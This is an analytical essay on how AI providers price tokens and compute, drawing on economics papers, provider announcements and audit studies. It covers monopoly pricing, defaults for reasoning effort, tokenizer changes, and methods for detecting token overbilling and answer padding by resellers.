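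Shortages may not last. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices had fallen sharply by October, which raised doubts about whether demand for computing was as limitless as investors had supposed. If providers end up with idle machines, using fewer tokens per task will again reduce their revenue wherever demand is inelastic, and longer tasks will again add to their profit.

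### What a monopolist would choose to sell

The square-root example has one user, whose tastes the provider knows. In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) study a monopolist that cannot tell its many kinds of customer apart. Each customer has a range of tasks and knows how much an accurate result on each would be worth. The provider sees neither those values nor which tasks the tokens are used for.

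In their main example, the accuracy of a task depends on input tokens *x*, output tokens *y* and fine-tuning tokens *z*, which adapt the model to the customer's own data and improve every task:

accuracy = *x*^α × *y*^β × (*b* + *z*)^γ

*b* is the quality of the model before fine-tuning. The exponents are positive and add up to less than one, so each increase in tokens improves accuracy by less. If α and β are both a quarter, there is no fine-tuning, and the amounts of input and output are equal, accuracy follows the same square-root curve as in the invented example.

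Bergemann and colleagues show that one number, θ, captures everything the provider needs to know about a customer's tastes, however varied they are. With those exponents, θ is the square root of the average squared value of the customer's tasks. A customer who values a quarter of its tasks at 1 and the rest at 0 has a θ of 0.5, as does a customer who values every task at 0.5. Both want the same total number of tokens, though the first uses four times as many on each task it values. The provider can therefore sell token budgets of different sizes and let customers decide how to divide them among their tasks.

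To set those budgets, the provider has to stop customers with a high θ from choosing the cheap packages meant for others. It does this by making the smaller packages less generous. For each customer it serves, it equates the marginal cost of quality with

φ(θ) = θ − (1 − *F*(θ))/*f*(θ)

where *F*(θ) is the share of customers below θ and *f*(θ) is the density of customers at θ. To maximise the joint gain, the provider would use θ itself. The second term is the profit it would lose on customers higher up if it made this package more attractive. The table applies the solution to a numerical case from the paper, in which every kind of token costs the same to supply.

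| Customer's θ | Output tokens that maximise the joint gain | Output tokens the monopolist sells | Price per token, relative to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0 | – |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2 times |
| 1.0 | 16.00 | 16.00 | Equal |

The monopolist sells too few tokens to every customer except the very largest, and none to those with θ below one third, who make up five ninths of the market. This is the opposite of the critics' complaint about AI vendors. When customers know what tokens are worth and control how they use them, market power leads to high prices and too little use, as it does in other industries.

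The last column shows prices under the assumption that customers pay an upfront fee and then a price for each token. As θ rises, the fee increases and the price per token falls towards cost. The paper's abstract describes markups as higher for more intensive users, but in its formulas those users pay a lower price per token. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), a summary of Smolin's work, also says that heavy users may pay less per token on average but more in total.

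A March 2026 revision of the paper, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, describes the best contract as a committed budget. The customer buys the budget and spends it on different kinds of tokens, which the provider prices at marginal cost within the plan. The provider profits from the budget itself, so the customer has no reason to choose a wasteful mix of input and output. The summary compares this to subscriptions with usage allowances and to discounts for committing to a minimum spend.

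Most providers charge software developers a single price per token with no upfront fee. The summary suggests that these providers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, because a price equal to marginal cost would maximise the joint gain. It notes that the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by around 90% in 16 months. But costs may have fallen too, and a uniform price can still be far above marginal cost.

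In a version of the model where one leading provider competes with open-source rivals that charge only their costs, Bergemann and colleagues find that customers with a low θ use the open-source models and those with a high θ stay with the leader. The leader offers those in between a budget large enough to stop them from buying tokens elsewhere. This middle group gains from the competition even though it never uses the open-source models. In practice, open-source models are about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones, according to Demirer and colleagues.

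All these results assume that customers decide how many output tokens to use for each task. The paper counts a model's hidden reasoning among those tokens, although customers only partly control it. A budget limits what the customer can lose, but if the model uses twice as many tokens as a task needs, the budget covers half as many tasks, and the customer may conclude that it needs a bigger budget.

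## When the provider decides how many tokens a task uses

Customers often let the provider decide how many tokens a task uses. The provider controls its model's test-time compute, the computing used to answer a request rather than to train the model. It can have the model reason for longer, or generate several answers and return the best one. The customer pays for all the tokens either way.

Competition should limit this, because customers who pay for useless reasoning can switch providers. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) works out how much it does.

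### How competing providers choose

In their model, several providers compete for the same kind of task. Each chooses a level of compute θ, which determines its price *p*(θ), its cost *c*(θ), and the average quality of its answers *q*(θ), measured in dollars. More compute raises all three. It also raises the profit on each task, *p*(θ) − *c*(θ), because the provider sells every token for more than it costs to produce.

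The value that a provider offers the user is

*V*(θ) = *q*(θ) − *p*(θ)

The joint gain from a task is *q*(θ) − *c*(θ), since the price only moves money from the user to the provider. A provider's total profit is its profit per task times its market share.

The paper models market share in two ways. In one, users choose perfectly, so the provider with the highest *V* gets every task. In the other, which is more realistic, a provider's share is proportional to e^(βV), so a higher *V* attracts more users but not all of them. The higher β is, the more closely users' choices follow *V*.

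An equilibrium is a set of compute levels at which no provider could earn more by changing only its own level. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists. They construct a quantity that rises whenever a provider makes a profitable change. Since there are finitely many combinations of levels, these changes must eventually stop.

When users choose perfectly, the provider that can make the best offer serves everyone. If *V*₂\* is the best offer any rival could make, the leading provider chooses

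the highest θ for which *V*₁(θ) > *V*₂\*

The leader therefore offers users a worse deal than it could, because it only has to beat its rivals' best deal. It uses the rest of its advantage for extra compute, which adds to its profit. Every equilibrium also has this form if β is finite but high enough.

### An example with two providers

The paper illustrates this with two providers that each have a low and a high setting. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

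| | Provider 1, low | Provider 1, high | Provider 2, low | Provider 2, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Worth to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.90 |
| Provider's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 | $0.625 | $12.50 |
| User's value after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 | $0.375 | −$10.60 |
| Provider's profit if chosen | $0.06 | $0.25 | $0.125 | $2.50 |
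| Joint gain | $1.15 | $0.80 | $0.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 1 wins the user with either setting, because provider 2 can offer at most $0.375. Provider 1 chooses the high setting, which earns four times the profit. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user but cost $0.75 to produce, so the joint gain falls by 30%.

A closer rival would prevent this. If provider 2's low setting cost $0.35 instead of $0.50, provider 2 would charge $0.44 and offer the user $0.56. Provider 1 could then keep the user only by switching to its low setting.

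The waste also depends on the fixed markup. If provider 1 could charge any price for this task, it could use the low setting, charge $1.02 and still beat its rival's offer. Its profit would be $0.77, three times what it earns from the high setting at the usual markup. It would then have no reason to waste compute, although the user would be worse off. The fixed markup is a reasonable assumption when a provider sets one price per token for every kind of task but can vary the amount of reasoning by task. Using more tokens is then its only way to charge more for a particular task.

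### Simulated markets with small models

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated such markets using measurements from twelve open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nine were ordinary models, which could generate between 1 and 64 answers to each question and return either the most common answer or the one a scoring model rated highest. The other three were reasoning models. The four question datasets covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions.

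The researchers took token prices from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and assumed a 25% markup. They also assumed values for accuracy ranging from $0.008 to $0.05. The paper describes these values as per percentage point, but its results imply they are per correct answer.

The largest loss the paper highlights was in school mathematics, when ordinary models returned the highest-rated of several answers. The best possible joint gain was 1.19 times the gain in equilibrium. The paper's introduction calls this 19% inefficiency, but the market lost 16% of the best possible gain. For reasoning models on the same questions, the loss was about 0.6%.

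Part of the problem is that users do not always pick the best provider. The main results use a β of 1,000, at which an offer worth a tenth of a cent more per question attracts 2.7 times as many users. The joint gain in school mathematics was about 20% lower than in a market where every user also goes to the best provider. When users chose almost perfectly, that gap shrank to 2% or less, but the gap in competition mathematics was still about 8% when models returned their most common answer.

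The gap also depends heavily on the assumed value of a correct answer. In the school mathematics case, halving that value widens the gap from 20% to 38%, while doubling it narrows the gap to 10%. The markup matters much less. Ordinary models used the same amount of compute at markups of 5%, 15% and 25%, because profit is a fixed fraction of the price at each markup, so the same choice maximises both.

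The small loss for reasoning models is weak evidence about long reasoning. The researchers could not set how long these models reasoned, so they generated 32 answers to each question and sorted them into five groups by length. They discarded answers longer than 2,048 tokens and those with almost no reasoning, which left 58.5% of the answers in school mathematics but only 3.1% in competition mathematics. No real customers took part, and the simulations leave out reputation and differences in what users want.

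### An auction that rewards efficient reasoning

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose replacing payment for compute with a reverse second-price auction, in which providers bid to serve the user. The user gives a platform some typical questions. Each provider chooses a level of compute, estimates the quality of its answers and submits that estimate with a price. The platform selects the provider offering the highest value, and the user pays

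payment = *q*₁ − *V*₂

where *q*₁ is the winner's quality and *V*₂ is the value the runner-up offered. After covering its cost *c*₁, the winner keeps *q*₁ − *c*₁ − *V*₂. It cannot change *V*₂, so it does best by choosing the compute that maximises *q*₁ − *c*₁, the joint gain. Asking for a higher price would not increase its payment and could lose it the task, so it bids its cost.

In the two-provider example, provider 2 would bid its cost of $0.50 and so offer the user $0.50 of value. Provider 1 would win with its low setting, receive $0.90 and make a profit of $0.65. The joint gain would return to $1.15, but the user would get $0.50, slightly less than under the wasteful arrangement. Without a strong runner-up, the winning provider keeps most of the benefit.

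The simulations show the same dependence on rivals. In school mathematics with ordinary models, the auction cut the number of answers generated per question from 16 to 2, raised users' value by 29% and reduced providers' profit by 28%. With reasoning models, it raised users' value by only 2.8% and tripled providers' profit.

The auction requires users to know what quality is worth to them. It also needs a reliable measure of quality, because a provider could otherwise win by exaggerating how good its answers are. The paper's remedy is for the platform to score a sample of the delivered answers and base the payment on the result, so that providers gain nothing by exaggerating. This could work for code that has to pass tests but would be much harder for a strategy report. Providers could also collude, for instance if the runner-up made a poor offer so that the winner would receive more.

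### How far a default can move the user

Many services let users adjust the amount of reasoning, which weakens the provider's control. In the model by Gundogan and colleagues, where a provider sets a default that users can change, accuracy rises with the number of reasoning tokens *r*:

accuracy = *D* + *A*(1 − e^(−*br*))

*D* is the accuracy without reasoning, *A* is the most that reasoning can add, and *b* determines how quickly the benefit levels off. A user who values a correct answer at *v*, pays *p* per token and loses *k* by waiting for each one would choose

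*r* = (1/*b*) × ln(*vAb*/(*p* + *k*))

At that point, one more token improves accuracy by just enough to justify its price and the wait. If even the first token would not improve accuracy that much, the user chooses no reasoning.

Users who would rather not adjust the default will accept any default within a range around the number of tokens they prefer. A provider that profits from each extra token chooses the top of that range. If extra tokens cost it much more than they bring in, it chooses the bottom. If the loss is smaller, it weighs that loss against the benefits of accurate answers, such as keeping customers.

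One of the paper's numerical cases uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. The published parameters imply that the user would choose about 1,800 reasoning tokens, while the provider sets a default of about 4,200. The extra tokens raise accuracy from about 13% to 28%. In the paper's monetary units, this improvement is worth about 35.5 to the user but costs 40.5 in charges and waiting. The user accepts the loss of 5 because the researchers set the value of keeping the default at 5.

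The researchers chose these economic values, and in this case they set the value of convenience at several times what the user would gain from the service by choosing the amount. The result therefore shows how a default could lead to overuse, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The paper also doesn't model flat fees, but the same reasoning suggests that a provider would prefer lower defaults for subscribers, because their extra tokens bring in no revenue.

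### Default effort in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

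Most users kept the default, which suggests that people value not having to adjust it, although some may have been happy with medium. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to start with each model's default and adjust it for the type of work they do, rather than task by task, which also gives defaults more weight.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and raised the default to a new level, "xhigh", on all plans. It also introduced task budgets, which let developers guide how many tokens the model uses on a long job.

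The desire to sell more tokens does not explain this sequence well. The March cut reduced what Anthropic could earn from customers paying by the token, and the April increases made subscribers more expensive to serve. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, which was a reason to lower the default but not to raise it. User complaints better explain the reversal, but they can restrain a provider only if it fears losing customers.

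In another change, on 26 March, Anthropic tried to save tokens by deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and could reuse less of its stored text. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A sudden rise in token use can therefore come from a mistake as well as a commercial decision.

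### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that decided whether to send a question to a reasoning model. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% in four months. The increase suggests that many people who wouldn't select a reasoning model themselves will use one if the service chooses it for them.

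In December 2025, OpenAI stopped this automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They then had to select a reasoning model themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing a report in WIRED, says the change affected hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI's motive for the change is less clear than the effect. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, attributes the change to cost. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that the router had reduced the number of daily users because people preferred quick answers to better ones. Both explanations may be true. Free users pay nothing for reasoning, so it costs OpenAI money and helps the company only if it keeps them coming back. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans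 kept the router.

### Tokens per task from one model to the next

Several developers have released models that use fewer tokens, which a provider trying to sell as many tokens as possible would have little reason to do. The table's first three rows come from a comparison by Tunguz. The Fable row gives measurements by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reported by Bray (2026) in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5*. The last two rows use the cost of a single drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, from Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. Dividing that cost by the output price gives an approximate number of tokens.

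| New model | Compared with | Price per token | Tokens used | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet | 67% higher | 76% fewer | 60% lower |
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 2.5 | – | 74% fewer | – |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | – | 25% fewer | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Same, but cached reads 75% cheaper | 69% more output | 18% higher |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, high effort | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 20% lower | 21% fewer | 37% lower |
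| GPT-6.2 Astra, max effort | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 20% lower | 75% more | 40% higher |

Opus 4.5 is the clearest evidence that developers don't always push for more tokens. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that the model outperformed the previous Opus while using fewer tokens, at a third of the price per token. The same customers would have had to use the model much more for Anthropic to earn as much revenue from them.

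Anthropic cut the price of cached reads for Fable 5.1, but the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests rose from $3.14 to $3.69 because the model produced so much more output. Bray found increases at every effort level across 57 runs, from 12% at high effort to 37% at low. Customers who looked only at the price list would have expected their bills to fall. Whether they got better value depends on how much the extra output improved the results.

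The GPT-6.2 models reduced token use again, at least at ordinary settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and more work within users' usage limits. micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compares models on real work and finds that both new models reason much less than their competitors, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned a fairly typical amount. It describes the release as widely panned and infers that OpenAI tuned the models to save money.

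The drop in reasoning is well supported, but cost-cutting is only one possible reason for it. OpenAI also cut Astra's price per token to the same level as Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The price cut passed some of the savings on to customers, and it fits the theory that a close rival limits how much compute a provider can profitably use. Subscriptions also give providers an incentive to economise, and if the critics are right about quality, the danger there is too little reasoning.

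### Changing what counts as a token

A provider can also change the bill by changing its tokenizer. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it kept Opus 4.6's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but warned that the new tokenizer could turn the same input into up to 35% more tokens.

In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville measured the tokenizer's effect on customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter, using over one million requests from people who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Prompt and answer lengths come from OpenRouter's own counter, which works the same way for every model.

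| Length of prompt, in OpenRouter tokens | Extra billed tokens for the same length of text | Change in length of answer | Change in cost for the same length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000–10,000 | 42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000–25,000 | 34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000–50,000 | 32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000–128,000 | 32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | 33% | +26% | +15.3% |

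Costs rose less than the token counts, mainly because many of the extra tokens were cached input, which cost a tenth of the normal price. In the longest prompts, 93% of them were cached. Short prompts cost slightly less because the new model gave much shorter answers.

By these figures, the same amount of text usually became more expensive, but a finished task may not have, because a better model might need fewer steps. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 used tokens more efficiently at every effort level in an internal coding test, where the model worked alone from a single prompt. The company says interactive work may differ and recommends that customers measure the change themselves.

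Anthropic says it changed the tokenizer to improve how the model processes text. It also announced the likely increase in token counts at launch, so customers were not secretly overbilled. But the unchanged price per token made the two models look equally expensive when they were not. A customer comparing models needs to know the cost of a finished task, because a developer can change both how many tokens a task takes and how much text each token holds.

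### Long answers that arise from training

A model may also use too many tokens because of how its developer trained it, even if no one intended to increase revenue. Gundogan and colleagues use an accuracy curve on which each extra reasoning token helps a little. On that curve, training that rewards only correct answers would always favor longer reasoning. A developer could correct this by subtracting a little from the reward for each token. A developer that cared mainly about test scores might not, and its model would then reason for too long regardless of how customers paid.

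Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7 gives this explanation some support. Anthropic says the model's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. The company tried to shorten the output through training, instructions and changes to how Claude Code displays reasoning. One instruction limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Later tests linked the instruction to a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it four days after release. A developer trying to sell more tokens would be unlikely to try to shorten output, and the result suggests that it is hard to cut length without losing quality.

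Comparing the same model under different billing arrangements could help separate the two explanations. A habit of writing long answers that was learned in training should affect subscribers and per-token customers alike. If a provider were lengthening answers to raise revenue, it would do so mainly for customers who pay by the token, for example by setting their default effort higher.

The two causes can also work together. A provider may train a wordy model by accident but have less reason to fix it if the extra words bring in revenue. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a provider tolerates long answers because they earn it more money or has tried to shorten them and failed.

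## Padding and overbilling that buyers cannot see

Economists call car repair a credence good because customers often cannot tell, even after paying, whether the car needed the recommended repair or whether the mechanic did it. Token buyers have a similar problem because they see the answer and the bill but not how much work the answer required.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three problems that can result. A garage overtreats customers if it does an expensive repair when a cheap one would have worked. It undertreats them if it does a cheap repair that doesn't fix the car. It overcharges them if it does a cheap repair and bills for an expensive one.

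In one survey, the US Department of Transportation estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The difference suggests that patients who can judge medical advice have less unnecessary surgery, although doctors' families may also differ in health.

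### When sellers overtreat and when they overcharge

Whether a seller overbills or overtreats depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a garage gets paid only if the car works afterwards. If the customer can't see what the mechanic did, a dishonest garage makes the most money by doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. Overtreating, which means doing the expensive repair when the cheap one is enough, would bring in the same money but cost the garage more. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it didn't do. It may then overtreat if the expensive repair is more profitable.

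Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market can keep sellers honest under three conditions: customers have similar needs, they have good reason to get the diagnosis and the repair from the same seller, and they can either verify what they received or have a legal claim if the repair doesn't work.

Prices then remove the seller's incentive to mislead customers. A garage that earns $50 on every repair, cheap or expensive, gains nothing by recommending the wrong one, and customers who understand this will pay more for its services. But under per-token pricing with a fixed markup, a longer answer earns the provider more. Token buyers' needs also vary widely, and buyers can't inspect hidden reasoning, so AI services don't meet the three conditions well.

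### Three ways to cheat on a token bill

A dishonest AI provider could overcharge buyers by misreporting tokens, or overtreat them by padding its answers. It could also serve a cheaper model than the one it sold. That is overcharging, and it is also undertreatment if the cheaper model doesn't do the job.

The table uses invented figures for an order of one million tokens. The price is $10, and an honest provider spends $8 on computing.

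| Provider's conduct | Customer pays | Provider spends | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $10.00 | $8.00 | $2.00 |
| Bills for 1.2 million tokens but produces 1 million | $12.00 | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| Pads the answers to 1.2 million tokens | $12.00 | $9.60 | $2.40 |
| Serves a model that costs half as much to run | $10.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |

Misreporting doubles the profit. The same amount of padding raises it by only 20%, because the provider has to produce the extra tokens. A dishonest provider would therefore rather misreport wherever customers can't check the count. If audits made the count reliable, padding would become more tempting. Misreporting only moves money from the customer to the provider, but padding also wastes computing.

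Secret padding differs from a high reasoning setting that the provider chooses openly, because customers can see the setting and often change it.

Hidden reasoning leaves the most room for misreporting. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that four OpenAI reasoning models produced between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each visible one. Vendors can have honest reasons for hiding this reasoning, since it is long and often confused in its raw form, and competitors could use it to copy the model.

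### One word, one token or four

Even when customers can see all the text, they can't be sure how many tokens the model used to write it. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), presented as a talk at ICML 2026, studies the incentive this gives providers to overcharge. Its plain-language summary gives the example of "Damascus", which a model could write as one token or as four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). The reader sees the same word either way, but the second version costs four times as much.

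A model picks its tokens one at a time, with some randomness, so it can produce the same word from different sequences of tokens. Only the provider sees which sequence the model used, so a buyer who knows how the model usually splits the word still can't verify the token count.

This kind of misreporting is limited because the provider can't split text into pieces smaller than single characters. If tokens average four characters, it could report at most about four times the true count. Misreporting hidden reasoning has no such limit, because the customer has no text to compare with the bill.

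Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest rival offers the same model for $5 but reports twice as many tokens as it generates. Both earn the same from each answer, but the rival looks cheaper and attracts more customers.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then ask whether publishing the model's probability for each reported token would solve the problem. Many services sample only from the model's most likely next tokens, so a customer could challenge any reported token outside that group. The researchers prove that finding the longest split of the text into tokens that would pass this check is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

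But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that looks for a split longer than the one the model produced, and tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With a small Llama model, a provider using the program could overcharge customers by up to 11.2% when the model chose from tokens that together covered 99% of the probability. The maximum was 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. The extra revenue exceeded the computing cost of checking that a split would pass.

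The program worked when the model chose its tokens quite randomly, as it might for creative writing. Publishing the probabilities would therefore still allow some overcharging, but much less than the fourfold limit.

### A price per character

The researchers propose charging for each character of text. They call a pricing rule incentive-compatible if the provider can never gain by misreporting how the model split the text into tokens. They prove that a rule that adds up a separate price for each token is incentive-compatible only if the total equals the sum of prices for the individual characters.

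If two splits of the same text had different prices, the provider could gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, the price must depend only on the text. One possible split makes every character its own token, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters. If all characters have the same price, customers pay in proportion to the text's length.

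A provider could charge per character and keep the same average profit margin by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At GPT-6 Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens and an average of four characters per token, that gives $12.50 per million characters. Writing "Damascus" a million times would then cost $100, however the model split the word into tokens. Under per-token pricing, it could cost $50 if the model used one token per word, or $200 if it used four.

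Under per-character pricing, the provider's costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In tests with the same small Llama model, the provider made a profit on 92–94% of answers. It lost money mainly on text with few characters per token, including many answers in languages other than English. People who write in those languages often pay more under per-token pricing, and charging per character would partly correct this. But it would also make them less profitable customers, so providers might be less keen to serve them.

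Charging by the character would also encourage providers to fit more text into each token. If Anthropic had charged this way, the new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 would not have made the same text more expensive unless the company had also announced a price rise.

Charging by the character does nothing about padding, because a longer answer also has more characters, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, since customers can't count characters they can't see. It would make little difference to a coding agent's bill, which is mostly for input.

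### How auditors check a bill

The same research group has designed a way to test the count for visible text. In the audit that Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose, an independent auditor has access to the model's probabilities. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer, and subtracts this from the number the provider reported. The difference, *E*, updates a running score that starts at 1:

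new score = old score × (1 + λ*E*)

The constant λ determines how much each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, *E* is zero on average, so the score does not tend to grow. The auditor raises an alarm when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest provider at 5% or less.

In the tests with a Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider added exactly three tokens to every answer, the score would grow by 21% with each answer and pass 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, passing 20 would take 45 answers. Real answers vary more than this, but the audit caught simulated cheats within about 70 answers and raised no false alarms in 150 trials with each of three honest providers.

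The auditor can also use bills that customers have saved, so a provider can't avoid detection by billing honestly once the audit begins. But the test requires the model's probabilities. Anyone can get these for an open model, but for a closed model the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or a legal order.

Hidden reasoning requires a different approach. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider computes a numerical fingerprint for each hidden token and sends the auditor a short code derived from all of them. The auditor later requests some of the fingerprints and checks them against the code, which prevents the provider from changing the count after sending the code. To catch filler, the auditor also tests whether the sampled reasoning is related to the answer. The method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when one token in ten was false. It works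 only if the provider agrees to take part.

Wang and colleagues estimate the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone. They train a small model on examples where the reasoning is visible. One version came within 33% of the true amount for 88% of general questions, but for only 58–64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Many of the errors cancelled out over many questions, so the estimated total was within 8% of the true total in every field except medicine, where it was off by 17%.

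This approach could therefore reveal heavy overbilling across many requests, but a customer could not use it to dispute a single charge or prove that a provider had added 5%. It also requires the provider to release genuine samples of its reasoning. If the model always reasons for too long, the estimator learns to treat that length as normal.

*Token Inflation* (2026) shows that dishonest providers can evade existing audits, because these rely on evidence that the providers control.

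### Tests of resellers

Resellers have been easier to test, because researchers can compare their service with the developer's own. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten anonymous resellers. The researchers used the developers' own services to train programs to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions. On those services, the programs recognised GPT-4o in 98% of answers and GPT-5 in 97%. At the reseller with the lowest scores, the figures were 47% and 13%.

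Such low scores suggest that some resellers were serving other models, probably cheaper ones. The scores are not conclusive, because a reseller could also make a model harder to recognise by changing its instructions or settings.

Lin and colleagues also compared each GPT-4o bill with the reseller's published prices. Eight of the ten bills matched, while the other two were 7.6% and 62.8% too high. OpenAI's own bill matched exactly.

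Checking a bill against the reseller's own token count shows only that the reseller multiplied correctly. One of the eight resellers reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI did for the same questions. It may have given longer answers, used another model, or reported a wrong count.

Seven resellers also reported no cached input, although OpenAI's service had cached almost half of the input. Losing the caching discount hardly affected these bills, because the test used little input. It would affect a coding agent's bills far more, because the agent re-reads its old context at every step.

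*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested five kinds of padding on four open models, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Every kind made answers more than 10.2 times as long on average, on every model, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points.

Readers would notice some kinds of padding more easily than others. An AI judge rated 98.5% of the ordinary answers as natural, compared with 97% for two of the five kinds of padding and only 25% for the kind that lengthened answers most. Multiple-choice questions allow very short answers, so the same padding might have a smaller proportional effect on a long coding job.

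Chen and colleagues then built an audit that needs no access to the model. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request to show the reasoning step by step. The request normally makes an answer much longer, but it lengthens it much less if the provider is already padding its answers.

In trials on the four open models, the audit detected padding 85.1% of the time, averaged over providers that padded from none to all of their answers. False alarms averaged less than 2% but reached 7.3% for one model told to be helpful.

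The researchers applied the audit to 15 anonymous third-party services selling OpenAI models. Seven scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, the threshold for a signal.

| Advertised model | Services tested | Services with a signal | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 1 | 0, 3 |
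| Codex auto-review | 1 | 0 | 1 |

False alarms are unlikely to explain seven signals if the audit was as reliable on these services as it was in the trials. It may not have been, because the researchers set it up using older and smaller open models. None of the services selling GPT-4o mini raised a signal, while four of the five selling GPT-5.4 mini did. The newer models may respond less to a request for step-by-step reasoning. That does not easily explain why the two services selling GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0 and 3, although one of them may have been serving another model. Six of the seven signals were also exactly at the threshold.

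All 15 services were third parties, so the results don't show how the same models would score if the auditor bought them directly from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues say a signal doesn't prove that a provider padded its answers on purpose. They also count any undisclosed change that increases billed output as padding, even if the provider made it to improve the answers, for example by telling the model to be thorough.

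None of these studies shows a model's developer misreporting tokens, secretly padding answers or swapping in a cheaper model, but they could not have detected all of these practices. OpenAI's matching bill was for GPT-4o, which doesn't produce hidden reasoning, so the match did not test how hidden reasoning is billed. Lin and colleagues used the developers' own services as the reference for each genuine model, so their test could not reveal whether a developer had swapped one of its own models for another.

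### How far reputation, contracts and the law protect buyers

A provider that misreports tokens breaks its own terms of service and risks its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that firms in other industries have cheated despite similar risks and close regulation, citing carmakers that falsified emissions data. Such cases show that the risk to reputation doesn't always deter cheating, but they aren't evidence that token fraud is common.

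Reputation deters cheating only if someone is likely to discover the cheating. A provider gains from cheating if the extra profit exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. A large developer could lose major customers, and some of its employees would have to know about the fraud. A little-known reseller has less to lose and may be able to start again under another name. This may be one reason the warning signs so far come from resellers, although researchers have also found resellers easier to test.

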